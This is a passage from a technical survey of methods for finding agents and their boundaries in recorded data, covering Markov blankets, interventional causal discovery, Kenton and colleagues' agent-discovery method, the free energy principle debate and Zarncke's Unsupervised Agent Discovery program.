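Another of their examples concerns an ecologist who studies fields with pest problems. Shrubs attract birds and birds eat pests, so shrubs and pests are independent given the number of birds. After the ecologist plants more shrubs, the two become dependent given the number of birds, as though the new shrubs repelled pests directly. This happens because the ecologist chose fields that already had pest problems. A field with many shrubs but only an average number of birds must be unattractive to birds for some other reason, so it probably had few birds before the planting. With so few birds, it could have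 had a pest problem without being especially prone to pests, so it now tends to have fewer pests than a field with as many birds but fewer shrubs.

Luo and colleagues represent this with a graph that has two copies of every variable the intervention affects, one for its value before the experiment and one for after. Selection depends on the earlier copies, and the two copies of a variable share random influences. Their algorithm uses this graph to recover causal links and selection as far as the data allow. Experiments on survivors, such as living animals or running programs, have the same problem.

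### Combining boundaries from several experiments

Each experiment cuts different arrows, so a target's Markov boundary can change from one experiment to the next. Yu, Liu and Li (2018), in *Discovering Markov Blanket from Multiple interventional Datasets*, prove what the separate boundaries reveal together. Their illustration has the same graph as the surroundings of the thermostat's switch:

sensor → switch → heater ← button

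Suppose the switch occasionally misfires, so that it is not a fixed function of the sensor. An experimenter who randomises one variable and then searches the resulting log would find these boundaries:

| Variable the experimenter sets | Boundary of the switch |
|---|---|
| None | sensor, heater, button |
| Sensor | sensor, heater, button |
| Button | sensor, heater, button |
| Heater | sensor |
| Switch | heater, button |

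Setting the heater cuts the arrows into it from the switch and the button, so both the heater and the button drop out of the Markov blanket. Setting the switch cuts the arrow into it from the sensor.

The union of the boundaries is the causal neighbourhood if, for the target and each other variable the experimenter manipulates, at least one experiment leaves that variable alone. An experiment that sets the heater and another that sets the switch are therefore enough. One gives the boundary {sensor} and the other gives {heater, button}, and together they make up the whole neighbourhood.

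If the experimenter sets the heater every time, the union is only {sensor}. The button is also missing, even though the experimenter did not set it, because it is connected to the switch only through the heater. If the experimenter sets the switch every time, the union leaves out the sensor.

If the experimenter never manipulates the target and manipulates each of its effects at least once, the variables common to all the boundaries are the target's direct causes. The switch's boundaries in the ordinary log and in the heater experiment share only the sensor, which is the switch's one direct cause. For an agent, this would separate the part of the boundary that perceives from the part that acts.

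The intersection rule fails in a case that its proof does not cover. Suppose a switch with no causes affects a heater and a fan, and a button also affects both. Setting the heater makes the switch's boundary {fan, button}, and setting the fan makes it {heater, button}. The intersection is {button}, but the button is not a cause of the switch. The proof assumes that setting an effect the button shares with the switch removes the button from the boundary, but here the button stays in because of the other shared effect.

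The rule is safe if a single experiment sets all the target's effects at once. An experimenter who does not know which variables are effects can randomise every variable except the target, each independently. The only remaining arrows then point into the target, so its boundary is exactly its direct causes.

Yu and colleagues assume faithfulness, no hidden common causes and correct independence tests. The union rule can sometimes work without faithfulness, as it did for X, Y and Z, but it keeps any variable wrongly included in any log. If an irrelevant variable has a 5% chance of passing the tests in each of ten logs, it has a 40% chance of entering the union. The intersection drops any real cause missed in even one log, so a cause that a search detects 80% of the time has only an 11% chance of appearing in all ten boundaries. Hidden common causes and selection also put false members into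 the union. If the untreated patients in the Alzheimer's trial are one of the logs, hearing stays in the union.

### How many experiments it takes

Eberhardt and colleagues consider each pair of variables to calculate how many experiments an analyst needs to learn a whole causal graph. Randomising only one variable in a pair shows whether it directly affects the other. Randomising neither shows whether a link exists, but may leave its direction open. Randomising both gives no information about the pair. In the worst case, each pair therefore needs one experiment that randomises exactly one of the two variables, and another that randomises neither or only the other one.

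Randomising several variables at once covers many pairs together. Number eight variables from 0 to 7 and write each number as three binary digits. In each of three experiments, randomise the variables that have a 1 in one particular place. Any two numbers differ in at least one digit, so some experiment randomises exactly one of the pair. An ordinary log then provides the second test for every pair, which makes four sets of data. In general, the worst case for N variables is:

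| Variables randomised per experiment | Sets of data needed | For 1,024 variables |
|---|---|---|
| One | N − 1 | 1,023 |
| At most k, where k is below N/2 | N/k − 1 + (N/2k) · log₂ k | 191 for k = 16 |
| Any number | log₂ N + 1, rounded down | 11 |

These figures assume faithful data, correct tests, and a graph with no loops, hidden common causes or selection. Eberhardt and colleagues conjecture that with hidden common causes, N experiments are enough if each randomises one variable, and 2 log₂ N are enough if each can randomise many. For 1,024 variables, that would be 1,024 single-variable experiments or 20 experiments that can each randomise many.

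Learning about a single target takes far fewer data sets. Under the same assumptions, three are enough, however many variables there are. An ordinary log gives the target's neighbourhood. An experiment that randomises everything except the target identifies its direct causes. An experiment that randomises only the target shows which of the remaining neighbours are its effects and which are other causes of those effects. These experiments are practical in a simulation, but in a house, randomising everything except the target would mean controlling the weather.

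All these counts are for experiments in which the experimenter controls the chosen variables completely and affects nothing else. Real interventions are often less precise. Suppose an experimenter adds heat to the heater's output instead of replacing it. This is a soft intervention, because the heater still responds to the switch. The switch's boundary stays {sensor, heater, button}, so the intersection rule would wrongly list all three as causes. If whatever sets the heater also sets the switch, the switch has no causes left in that experiment, and the intersection is empty. In both cases, the union of the boundaries from the experiment and an ordinary log is still correct.

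Sometimes nobody knows which variables an experiment changed, as when laboratories pool data on gene knockdowns. Yu and colleagues designed the program MIMB for such data. It reports the union of the target's blankets across datasets as the full blanket, and their intersection as the target's direct causes, but it cannot check whether the experimenters intervened on the target itself. Given an ordinary log of the thermostat and one recorded while someone set the switch, it would wrongly report the heater and button as causes of the switch.

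Luo and colleagues describe a more general approach, in which the analyst combines the logs and adds a variable that records which experiment each case came from. The variables directly linked to this new variable are the experiment's targets. Analysts can run FCI on the combined data to allow for hidden common causes. The approach fails when cases are selected before the experiment, which is why it would mislead the doctor in the Alzheimer's trial.

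### Agents as systems that would adapt

The experiments so far treat an agent's decision like any other variable. In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) use interventions to identify which variables are decisions. They define an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects on the world. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not an agent, because it would not change if the pipe were wider.

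"Discovering Agents" uses a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares as its main example. The mouse chooses to go left or right, but the floor is icy, and it ends up on the side it chose only 75% of the time. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time, so going right gets the cheese 70% of the time and going left 30%. If someone moves the cheese so that it is on the left 90% of the time, going left becomes the better choice, and a mouse that learns of the change will switch. It will also switch if it learns that the ice has become so slippery that it will end up on the wrong side 75% of the time.

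To describe this, Kenton and colleagues give each ordinary variable a second variable, its mechanism, which determines how the ordinary one depends on its direct causes. The mouse's choice, its final position and whether it gets the cheese are ordinary variables. Their mechanisms are the mouse's policy, the iciness of the floor and the distribution of the cheese. Changing a mechanism changes the situation over many trials, so the mouse can learn about it, whereas changing an ordinary variable affects only one trial. The method has three steps:

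1. For each ordered pair of variables, including mechanisms, set all the others to fixed values, vary the first, and check whether the distribution of the second changes. If it does for any setting of the others, draw an arrow.
2. For each arrow between two mechanisms, check whether it is "terminal". The arrow from the mechanism of W to the mechanism of V is terminal if it remains when W no longer affects anything else, and disappears when V no longer affects anything else.
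3. Label V as a decision and W as a utility, meaning something the agent values for its own sake. Decisions and utilities connected by terminal arrows belong to the same agent.

In the mouse example, step 1 draws arrows to the mouse's policy from both the iciness and the distribution of the cheese. If the mouse's position no longer affected whether it got the cheese, its policy would stop depending on the iciness, so the arrow from the iciness is not terminal. The arrow from the distribution of the cheese is terminal, so the program labels the mouse's choice a decision and getting the cheese a utility.

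The second part of the terminal test excludes systems that react without aiming at anything. Suppose a fixed program always heads for the side where it sees the cheese, and the model omits what the program sees. Moving the cheese changes how often the program goes right, so step 1 draws an arrow. But the program would make the same movements even if they had no effect on its position, so the arrow is not terminal and the program does not count as an agent.

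Step 1 avoids many of the earlier failures. Because it sets every other variable, it finds the inputs to an exclusive-or and all three sensors of the majority controller. It also separates causes from copies and does not mistake a hidden common cause for an effect. It needs no faithfulness assumption and allows loops among the mechanisms. However, it can require many comparisons. The thermostat log has seven variables, or fourteen with mechanisms, and if each had only two possible settings, step 1 would need up to about 745,000 comparisons. Kenton and colleagues note that faster methods exist but usually require stronger assumptions.

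By this definition, an ordinary thermostat is not an agent. If someone altered the heater so that it cooled the room, the thermostat would still switch it on when the room was cold. Its designers would have built it differently had they known about the change, so the thermostat and its design process together do count as an agent. Kenton and colleagues make the same distinction for reinforcement learning, in which rewards shape a program's behaviour. The training process is an agent, but the trained policy usually isn't, because it stops adapting when training ends.

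*Discovering when an agent is present in a system* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022), a summary for general readers, presents the method mainly as a check on diagrams that researchers draw by hand. For example, some training methods combine an actor, which chooses actions, with a critic, which predicts their rewards. A diagram that treats only the critic as an agent implies that the system has no incentive to influence the reward. The method finds that both are agents, because the critic adapts to changes in how actions lead to rewards, and the actor adapts to how it is scored.

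### Objections to the method

Kenton and colleagues prove that the method labels every variable correctly under five assumptions:

- Each connected group of decisions and utilities belongs to a single agent, and each decision can affect a utility of the agent that makes it.
- Every agent acts optimally after any change to the mechanisms, taking into account that the other agents do too.
- Agents break ties between equally good policies in a fixed order, so they do not switch without a reason.
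- Only decisions have mechanisms that receive terminal arrows.
- The experimenter can replace any mechanism with any deterministic rule, in a way the agents can respond to.

The second is the least realistic, since it rules out agents that learn slowly, make mistakes or cannot work out the best response. The method can still find decisions when agents are not fully optimal, but it may then also mislabel other variables as decisions.

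Kenton and colleagues show two cases in which the first assumption fails. In one, a human and a robot work towards exactly the same utility, and the method merges them into one agent. In the other, each of two agents makes a choice that directly affects only the other's utility, and the method treats one agent's decision as an ordinary variable.

The result also depends on which variables the model includes. If a decision is missing, the method may label its direct effects as decisions, and if a utility is missing, it may label the utility's direct causes as utilities. A coarser model of the actor-critic system that leaves out the critic contains only one agent, and Kenton and colleagues call that description accurate too.

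Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, generalise this point. They argue that whether a system is an agent always depends on prior choices about where its boundary lies, which causal variables to use, what counts as having a goal, and what counts as adapting. They call these choices arbitrary, which seems too strong. Once an analyst has fixed the variables, Kenton and colleagues' experiments have definite results, and Abel and colleagues themselves suggest choosing among descriptions by how well they predict or explain. But their argument is still an obstacle to automatic search, because on their account a test for agency needs the boundary as an input.

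The distinction between mechanisms and ordinary variables causes a similar problem. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) point out that the same causal model can be written with or without mechanism variables, and that the method finds an agent only in the version with them. The researchers, two of whom had worked on *Discovering Agents*, also object that the method requires the model to contain the agent's utilities, gives only a yes-or-no answer, and is too theoretical to apply.

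Language models make the distinction especially hard to draw. Suppose a model with fixed weights controls a character in a simulated world, detects that gravity has weakened, and changes its plans. The model is an agent if the mechanism of its actions is the plan it forms while running, because that plan has adapted, but not if the mechanism is the fixed network, which has not. The definition does not specify which mechanism to use.

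MacDermott and colleagues instead propose a graded measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness, which is how much better an observer can predict a system's behaviour by assuming that it pursues a given goal than by guessing at random. For each level of success at the goal, they find the most random policy that achieves it, then keep the one that best predicts the behaviour. Suppose a mouse can see cheese that is equally often on its left and right. If it always goes towards the cheese, it scores 1 bit, the maximum for a choice between two options. If it does so 80% of the time, it scores 0.28 bits, and if it moves at random, it scores zero.

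The measure gives a different result for the thermostat. A thermostat that always heats a cold room and never a warm one would score the maximum for the goal of keeping the room near its set point. If someone then made the heater cool the room, the thermostat would do exactly the wrong thing every time but still score the maximum, because a policy that consistently does as badly as possible also gets the top score. MacDermott and colleagues mention that a minus sign could mark such cases, but Kenton and colleagues look for a change in behaviour.

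The graded measure also can't be computed from a log alone, because that requires running different policies in the system's environment. The score depends on the choice of variables too, since any deterministic system scores the maximum if the goal is to produce its own actions. The measure covers only the situations in which behaviour was measured, so researchers can mistake a goal that happened to fit those situations for the real one. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that measuring behaviour under interventions, as Kenton and colleagues do, might fix this, but leave it to future work.

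*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) defines an agent as a map that assigns a policy to every possible intervention on the environment, and calls the agent robustly capable if its policy is optimal under each intervention. A log from a single unchanging environment contains at most one entry of that map.

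## Why an agent's boundary is harder to learn than one variable's

The learning procedures described so far start from a named target, such as the thermostat's switch. A program looking for agents has no such target, so it must work out which variables are inside the agent as well as which ones separate the inside from everything else. Twenty variables can be divided into inside, boundary and outside in 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion, ways. Dividing the boundary into active and passive parts raises the number to about 1.1 trillion.

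The main difficulty, more than the number of divisions, is that a group of variables can have a Markov blanket without being an agent. Every group has a blanket, because all the variables outside the group always form one. Most groups in a sparse graph also have a smaller one. In the thermostat log, if the data are faithful, the weather and the override button together have the boundary {room, later room, heater, switch}, which separates them from the sensor reading, but nobody would call the weather and the button an agent.

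### From members' boundaries to the group's

Liu and Liu (2018), in *Markov Blanket and Markov Boundary of Multiple Variables*, prove that a group's boundary is the union of its members' boundaries, minus the members themselves, provided that a condition they call local intersection holds. The sensor's boundary is {room, switch} and the switch's is {sensor, heater, button}, so the two together have the boundary {room, heater, button}.

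For a group of two variables, T₁ and T₂, the proof takes three steps. Let N be the union of their boundaries, excluding T₁ and T₂, and let R be the set of all other variables.

1. T₁'s boundary lies inside N and T₂, so T₁ is independent of R given N and T₂.
2. In the same way, T₂ is independent of R given N and T₁.
3. By the intersection property, T₁ and T₂ together are independent of R given N.

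With this rule, a program needs to learn only twenty boundaries, one for each variable, to work out the boundaries of all the million or so groups that twenty variables can form. The hard part is deciding which groups matter.

Local intersection is weaker than the full intersection property. It requires only that no two parts of the group can replace each other as sources of information about the outside, and that no two sets of outside variables can replace each other as sources of information about the group. Copies inside an agent violate it. If the thermostat's circuit stores the switch's position in a second memory cell, the switch's boundary is {cell} and the cell's boundary is {switch}. Removing the switch and the cell from the union of these boundaries leaves nothing, so the rule implies that the pair is independent of everything outside it, although its real boundary is {sensor,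 heater, button}.

The rule can fail even when two variables aren't exact copies. In one of Liu and Liu's examples, A and B each take three values and agree only on whether the value is 3, and a third variable C depends only on that. The rule gives the pair an empty boundary, but the real one is {C}, which shares 0.97 bits with the pair. Engineers often give agents backup memory or duplicate processors for safety, and a search for well-separated groups that used this rule would rank these duplicated parts as the best separated.

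The error can occur only if each member is in the other's boundary, so a program can check for this condition. Liu and Liu's algorithm IAMBS starts with the union of the two boundaries, runs a greedy search for the second member with the first left out of the log, and then removes variables that aren't needed. When the switch is left out of the log, the memory cell depends on the sensor, the heater and the button, so the search finds them.

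Liu and Liu show that an ordinary greedy search can fail if it treats the group as a single variable with several components. In a system they constructed, a pair of variables is independent of each of two others but dependent on the two together, so a search that adds one variable at a time stops immediately. The composition property has to hold for the whole group, and they point out that it has more chances to fail there than for a single variable.

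### Snapshots of a changing system

Because agents act over time, there are two ways to look for their boundaries in a log of their behaviour. One is to treat each record as a snapshot and look for variables that are independent of one another at the same moment. The other is to examine how the state at one moment affects the state at the next. The two approaches can give different boundaries for the same system.

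Suppose an environment variable E drives a boundary variable B, which drives an inside variable I. Each decays towards zero at rate 1, and independent noise of equal strength disturbs all three:

dE/dt = −E + noise, dB/dt = E − B + noise, dI/dt = B − I + noise.

E reaches I only through B, and I affects neither of the others. After a while the variances and covariances settle at constant values, which analysts can find from an equation in Aguilera, Millidge and colleagues (2021), in *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?*. With the noise scaled so that E has variance 1, the covariance of E and B grows at rate 1, because E drives B, and shrinks at twice its own size, because both variables decay. It therefore settles at 0.5. The same reasoning gives covariances of 0.25 for E and I and 0.875 for B and I, and a variance of 1.5 for B. Then

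Cov(E, I | B) = 0.25 − 0.5 × 0.875 / 1.5 ≈ −0.04.

If B were a Markov blanket between E and I, this would be zero. It isn't zero because B's present value doesn't reveal its past. If E is high while B is only average, B has probably been rising. I follows B with a delay, so I is probably still low.

How large the dependence is varies with the pattern and strength of the influences. This table shows the partial correlation of E and I given B, when each influence has strength 0.5 or 1. In every row, E and I affect each other only through B, if at all:

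| Influences | Strength 0.5 | Strength 1 |
|---|---|---|
| E → B → I | −0.003 | −0.04 |
| E ← B → I | 0.06 | 0.2 |
| E ⇄ B ⇄ I, equal in both directions | 0 | never settles |

A partial correlation of −0.04 would take about 2,500 independent snapshots to detect half the time, so B might look like an exact blanket in a short log. When B drives both E and I, the dependence between them given B is much stronger, because each carries traces of B's past. Only the system with equal influences in both directions has an exact blanket. Unlike living things, such a system is in equilibrium, meaning that a film of it would look the same played backwards.

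### The dispute over the free energy principle

Theoretical neuroscientists have argued over this gap between influences and snapshots. According to Karl Friston's free energy principle, if a system persists and has a Markov blanket, its internal states behave as though they were inferring the state of the environment. The blanket consists of sensory variables, which the inside does not directly influence, and active variables, which the environment does not directly influence. The argument requires the inside and the environment to be independent given the blanket in snapshots taken once the system has settled into a steady state. Early versions assumed this was true whenever the inside and the environment did not directly influence each other.

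Biehl, Pollock and Kanai (2020), in *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle*, proved that having the right pattern of influences and having a steady-state blanket are separate conditions, by giving two linear systems that each meet only one of them. They also examined an assumption, added in later versions of the theory, that rules out some of the circulating motion that keeps a system away from equilibrium. Combined with the required pattern of influences, this assumption implies that the sensory variables cannot directly affect the inside and the active variables cannot directly affect the environment. Biehl and colleagues doubt that "sensory" and "active" are still the right words for such variables.

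Friston, Da Costa and Parr (2020) accepted in *Some interesting observations on the free energy principle* that neither condition implies the other, and that early accounts had not made this explicit. They replied that the principle applies only to systems that satisfy both conditions. This answers the counterexamples but does not establish how many real systems the principle covers.

According to Aguilera and Millidge's group, very few systems whose inside and outside interact only through a boundary have a Markov blanket at steady state, at least among linear systems with weak influences. They found that when a single boundary variable drives both the inside and the outside, the two generally remain dependent given the boundary, unless several such effects cancel. The blanket approximately holds in systems where influence runs in one direction around a loop, from environment to sensors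 to inside to actions and back to the environment. The chain from E to B to I is part of such a loop, which is why its dependence is so small. Even these blankets generally disappear as the influences get stronger.

Heins and Da Costa (2022), in *Sparse coupling and Markov blankets*, agreed that a lack of direct influence does not guarantee a blanket and worked out when it does for systems whose steady state is normally distributed. They defended the principle by arguing that if each variable interacts with only a few neighbours, the terms that would break the blanket become more likely to vanish as the number of variables grows. They acknowledged that this depends on whether interactions in real systems are local.

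Aguilera, Poc-López and colleagues (2022), in *Knitting a Markov blanket is hard when you are out-of-equilibrium*, tested two nonlinear systems of six variables each. The first was a pair of linked Lorenz systems, a standard model of chaos, in which Friston and co-authors had earlier found a blanket by approximating the steady state with a normal distribution. When Aguilera and colleagues instead estimated the distribution from ten million simulated trajectories, the inside and outside were dependent given the boundary. The second was a network of six on-off units with random connections. It had an exact blanket when the connections were equal in both directions. When they were unequal, the dependence between inside and outside given the boundary grew as the network got further from equilibrium. Aguilera and colleagues caution that six variables are too few to test the argument from size.

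Some papers still support that argument. *On Bayesian Mechanics* (2022) concludes that blankets are rare in small systems but ubiquitous in large ones. *One person's modus ponens* (2022) cites the same work but adds that it relies on "soft" blankets, which let some influence through. A "blanket index" measures how far a system is from a perfect blanket, which has an index of zero.

If the argument from size is right, almost any two distant parts of a large system have a near-perfect blanket between them, so finding one is very weak evidence that either part is an agent.

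### Paths and transitions

Some defenders of the free energy principle now use paths, the histories of variables over time, instead of snapshots. Sakthivadivel (2022), in *Regarding Flows Under the Free Energy Principle*, says that the critics' derivations are largely correct for states but conjectures that a version based on paths avoids the problem. *Metacognitive particles, mental action and the sense of agency* (2024) defines a blanket as a set of boundary paths that make the internal and external paths independent. *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery* (2025) also says that its blankets apply to paths and not to the steady state.

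Conditioning on B's whole path solves the problem in the example. Given that path, E adds no information about I, because I depends only on B's history, its own starting value and its own noise. However, a path-based blanket can fail if one boundary variable responds to both the inside and the outside. Holding that variable's path fixed then makes the inside and outside dependent, just as holding the heater fixed makes the switch and the button dependent. Friston's division of the boundary into sensory and active variables prevents this, because neither kind responds to both sides.

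Critch instead measures infiltration over transitions from one moment to the next. In the chain from E to B to I, infiltration is almost zero if the time step is short, because I's next value depends on the present values of I and B. *«Boundaries», Part 3a* acknowledges that Critch's division into inside, boundary and environment is close to Friston's. But Critch builds on Pearl's causal graphs and rejects the assumption that organisms minimise free energy, partly because many organisms settle for outcomes that are good enough.

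Transitions have a weakness of their own, which is that the result depends on the length of the step. In the example, treating B as the passive boundary gives these leaks:

| How an analyst measures the leak from E to I | Bits |
|---|---|
| Transitions, time step 0.1 | 0.00007 |
| Snapshots | 0.001 |
| Transitions, time step 1 | 0.02 |

With a step of 1, E has time to change B, and B has time to change I, before the next record. The longer step makes the measured leak nearly 300 times larger, and larger than the leak in snapshots, even though the system hasn't changed. The resolution of time is crucial for a program that works from a log, because whoever set up the log has already chosen it. Critch mentions that a parameter for it could be added later, but does not think it crucial.

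A more serious problem arises when data are recorded much more slowly than an agent's feedback loop runs. Garcez Vicente, van Seeventer and Salehkaleybar (2026), in *Data-Driven and Cycle-Agnostic Covariate Selection for Nonparametric Causal Effect Estimation*, study snapshots of systems whose causal graphs contain loops. In such data, a variable has the same Markov boundary as it would in a loop-free graph where all members of the loop are directly linked to each other and every outside cause of one member causes all of them. This result assumes that the loop settles to a single state and that the data contain no accidental independences.

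If a house's room, sensor, switch and heater all settle between records, their result implies that the switch's boundary contains every other member of the loop, along with the weather and the button. The same is true of the room's boundary. The data therefore reveal no boundary between the thermostat and the room it controls, however many records there are.

### Agents that move

All the examples so far assign each variable permanently to the inside, the boundary or the outside. That is reasonable for a thermostat on a wall, but not for an animal. Abram Demski argues against such assignments in his post *Agent boundaries aren't Markov blankets*, and credits the argument to Sam Eisenstat.

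In a causal graph of the physical world with one variable for each small region of space at each moment, a Markov blanket is a fixed set of variables. Such a set can enclose an agent that stays still or moves along a predictable path. But nearly everything we would call an agent moves in response to what it senses, so no fixed set of variables always contains the whole agent and nothing else.

A fixed set of variables that is certain to contain a moving agent must include everywhere the agent could be. For example, a robot in a corridor moves one cell left or right at each step, depending on where it sees light. After t steps it may be in any of t + 1 cells. With one variable for each cell at each moment, a set certain to contain the robot over the first ten moments, counting the start, needs 1 + 2 + … + 10 = 55 variables, but the robot occupies only ten of them. The 55-variable set has a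 Markov blanket, but that blanket encloses the whole region the robot could reach, most of which is empty corridor.

Waiting to see which way the robot goes doesn't help, because a Markov blanket describes a probabilistic model before anyone learns the values of particular variables. Once we know all the values, every set is trivially a blanket, because known facts carry no further information about one another. Demski considers giving the agent its own variable at each moment, wherever it is, as a possible solution. But anyone who can build that model already knows what the agent is and doesn't need blankets to find it.

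John Wentworth replied that the argument covers only blankets made of variables in the original graph. A blanket can be any random variable that makes two parts of the world independent, including a complicated function of the physical state. "The temperature at the surface of the robot" is such a function, and refers to a different cell at each moment. Wentworth conceded that the simplest version of the idea lacks an account of where the agent is, but still expected agent boundaries to be basically Markov boundaries.

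Demski then added a note to the post saying that the argument had unnecessarily assumed that the blanket has to relate neatly to a causal model. The retraction is only partial, because Critch's proposal, Demski's original target, requires a boundary to have a causal direction so that one part can count as perception and another as action. If the blanket is an arbitrary function of the physical variables, it is hard to say what causes it or what it causes.

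An experimenter could make the light at the robot's sensor bright by switching on a lamp or by carrying the robot to a cell that is already lit. Both give the sensor the same reading, but the robot's next few steps will take it through different cells. In a model that leaves out the robot's position, the two count as the same intervention, so bright light at the sensor has no single effect. One commenter on the post suggested requiring a consistent match between interventions on the detailed model and interventions on the simpler one. That would restore the causal meaning, but for a moving agent somebody still has to find a simpler model that meets the requirement.

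Critch's definition is more flexible than Demski's post suggests. It splits the world's state using functions of the whole state, and the parts need not be distinct regions of space. So the corridor could be described by the robot's position, its internal state, and the contents of the other cells, located relative to the robot. But allowing functions makes the search far larger. Twenty binary variables have about a million joint states, so the number of yes-or-no functions of them has more than 300,000 digits. Many of these functions also give useless blankets. For example, a complete copy of the inside hides everything else, as the diagnostic record of the switch's position did.

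### The modeller's choice of variables

Bruineberg, Dołęga and colleagues (2022) raise a more general objection in *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets*. They distinguish "Pearl blankets", which are features of a model that help a scientist make inferences, from "Friston blankets", which are supposed to be physical boundaries between agents and their environments. They argue that the mathematics supports only Pearl blankets, and that treating these as physical boundaries requires additional philosophical premises. On this view, the modeller largely determines the boundary by choosing the variables.

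They introduce blankets with a textbook example about a burglar alarm, which also shows how much the choice matters. A burglar or a cat can cause movement in a house. Movement or a power surge can set off the alarm. Two neighbours, Gloria and John, phone the owner when they hear it, though John's tinnitus sometimes makes him phone when there is no alarm. The boundary of "movement" changes with the list of recorded variables, although nothing in the house does:

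| Variables in the model | Boundary of "movement" |
|---|---|
| All eight | burglar, cat, alarm, power surge |
| All eight, plus the motion detector's signal to the alarm | burglar, cat, signal |
| All except the alarm | burglar, cat, power surge, both neighbours' calls, tinnitus |

Leaving out the alarm puts every remaining variable into the boundary, because the two calls are now the best evidence about the alarm, and the power surge and the tinnitus help explain the calls.

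One of the 35 commentaries published with the article replies that we should not expect a general theory of agents to give a single boundary, and that relying on extra assumptions does not make a boundary arbitrary. Another says that the difference lies in the models rather than in two types of blanket, so a blanket can be a physical boundary if the model meets certain conditions. *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle* (2022) also favours a continuum of interpretations over a sharp split.

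The first reply is convincing but incomplete. A cell, the animal it belongs to and the animal's herd can all have real boundaries, and a biologist's choice to study one of them is not arbitrary. But the biologist knows which one is under study before choosing what to measure. A program that receives only a log is limited to the variables the log's designer chose, and the designer may have been interested in something else. For example, a program could not find the boundary of a single animal from an hourly log of the herd's position.

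## Programs that look for agents in recorded data

At least two programs search recorded data for whole agents or objects without a target named in advance. Gunnar Zarncke, founder of the German alignment nonprofit aintelope, released Unsupervised Agent Discovery in December 2025. Jeff Beck and Maxwell Ramstead published a more general method earlier that year in *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery*.

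Zarncke is continuing the project in 2026. One aim listed on its page, Foresight Institute's *Gunnar Zarncke*, is to let regulators detect agents in a system without relying on its designers' descriptions. (Muppidi (2025), in *Learning to See Agents with Deep Variational Inference*, uses the same phrase for a different task, identifying intentional agents in raw perceptual data.)

### Unsupervised Agent Discovery

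Zarncke's program starts from a table with one column per variable and one row per time step. It then works as follows:

1. Drop the variables that hardly change.
2. Group the rest into N clusters, so that variables with high mutual information end up together. The method, agglomerative clustering, starts with every variable on its own and keeps joining the closest groups until N remain.
3. Test each cluster for a blanket. Given the cluster's present state, its next internal state should be independent of the environment's next state, apart from a leak smaller than a threshold ε.
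4. If the tests fail, reduce N and go back to step 2.
5. Label each variable in a cluster as a sensor, an action or an internal variable, and label everything left over as environment.

Step 4 can only make agents bigger, because reducing N merges existing clusters and never moves a variable from one to another. Merging is therefore the program's only response to a leak. If only one cluster remains, nothing is left outside it and the test passes automatically.

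The test in step 3 is also weaker than a requirement of zero infiltration. Suppose the environment's state is a new coin toss at every step, and each result goes straight into the agent's memory without passing through a sensor. Infiltration is one bit per step, but the test doesn't detect it, because it compares the agent's next state with the environment's next state, which is a new toss independent of the one in memory.

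Regulators can cause errors before the test starts. If a thermostat holds the room temperature steady enough, step 1 drops the temperature as inactive. In Kennaway's simulated controller, the output tracked the outside disturbance and not the controller's own perception, so step 2 would cluster the output with the disturbance and leave the perception out.

Zarncke tested the program on simulated agents, which were simple state machines in a shared environment. The log recorded every variable.

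The program quickly merged agents that shared resources or interacted in other ways. Suppose two robots share a charger that serves one at a time. At each step, each robot asks for the charger at random, half the time. If both ask, a coin toss decides which one gets it. Whether a robot received charge is part of its internal state. When robot 1 asks, exactly one of the two gets the charge, so their next states are opposites. Averaged over all steps, robot 1's next state carries 0.41 bits of information about robot 2's next state, even given robot 1's present state. With a low threshold, the program has to merge them. If each robot had a current sensor, and its charge followed the sensor one step later, there would be no leak, because the dependence would run through a sensor. So the merger depends on what the log contains and how finely it divides time. Zarncke thinks the merger makes sense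 for a strict test, but that a useful boundary lies where an agent can have an effective policy from inputs to outputs, even if the boundary leaks.

The program also classified several separate solar panels as one agent because they responded identically to the sun, which is another case of redundancy. A single panel would pass the leakage test too, since its own sensor reading already determines its next state. The test therefore does not distinguish one panel from the whole set, and the clustering step joins whatever is most alike. Small differences between the panels would not change this. If each panel is on half the time and has an independent 1% chance of showing the wrong state, any two still share 0.86 bits of information out of a possible 1. Holding the sunlight fixed would reduce that to zero, but the clustering step does not do this.

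Variables that seldom changed got the wrong labels, even for simple agents. Zarncke rewrote the state machines to remove rare changes, and recommends that a practical version flag such variables. Part of the problem is sample size, since a variable that changes once in 1,000 steps changes only about ten times in a log of 10,000. But more data would not fully solve it, because the mutual information between two variables can't exceed the uncertainty in either one. If someone presses a machine's emergency stop in 3 of every 10,000 steps, the button can provide at most 0.004 bits per step about any other variable. A program with ε set at 0.01 bits would never detect a leak through that button, however long the log.

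Zarncke warns that an overlooked common cause can make the program misidentify an agent's boundary or miss the agent altogether, and gives the example of a language model that runs on several computers and depends on human operators. Zarncke also warns about agents that change their behaviour during the recording and agents whose internal states nobody can record. Researchers can often record the internal states of an AI system but not those of a person, so the method is better suited to detecting AI agents than to protecting people from them.

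Zarncke also proposes measurements that the program does not yet make. An internal variable would count as memory if its past values helped to predict the agent's next internal state, given the present values of the other variables. Another measure would show whether one agent's memory predicts a second agent's actions. All of these take the boundaries as given, so the program couldn't apply the second measure to two agents it had merged.

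### Dynamic Markov blanket detection

Beck and Ramstead want to find objects of any kind, including flames and waves, which keep their identity while the matter in them changes. They accept that almost any part of a system has a Markov blanket, so they add parsimony as a second criterion. Their program looks for the division into objects and surroundings that gives the simplest description of how the whole system behaves.

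The program fits a model with two layers. The lower layer contains the measurements, such as the position and speed of each ball in a toy. The upper layer contains three small groups of hidden summary variables: s for the environment, b for the boundary and z for the inside. They change according to

next (s, b, z) = A · (s, b, z) + constant + noise,

where A is a matrix of coefficients. The entries through which s would directly affect z, or z would directly affect s, are zero. Every measured element carries a label at each moment (environment, boundary or inside), and its measurements depend only on the summary variables for that label.

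The labels can change over time, so the program can follow a moving agent, which it couldn't do with a fixed set of variables. But an element must spend at least one step in the boundary when it passes between inside and environment, which limits how far an object can move between records. Suppose an object in a row of cells has an inside three cells wide and a boundary one cell thick at each end. If it moves one cell per record, every cell it reaches becomes boundary first. If it moves two, one cell goes straight from environment to inside, which the model doesn't allow.

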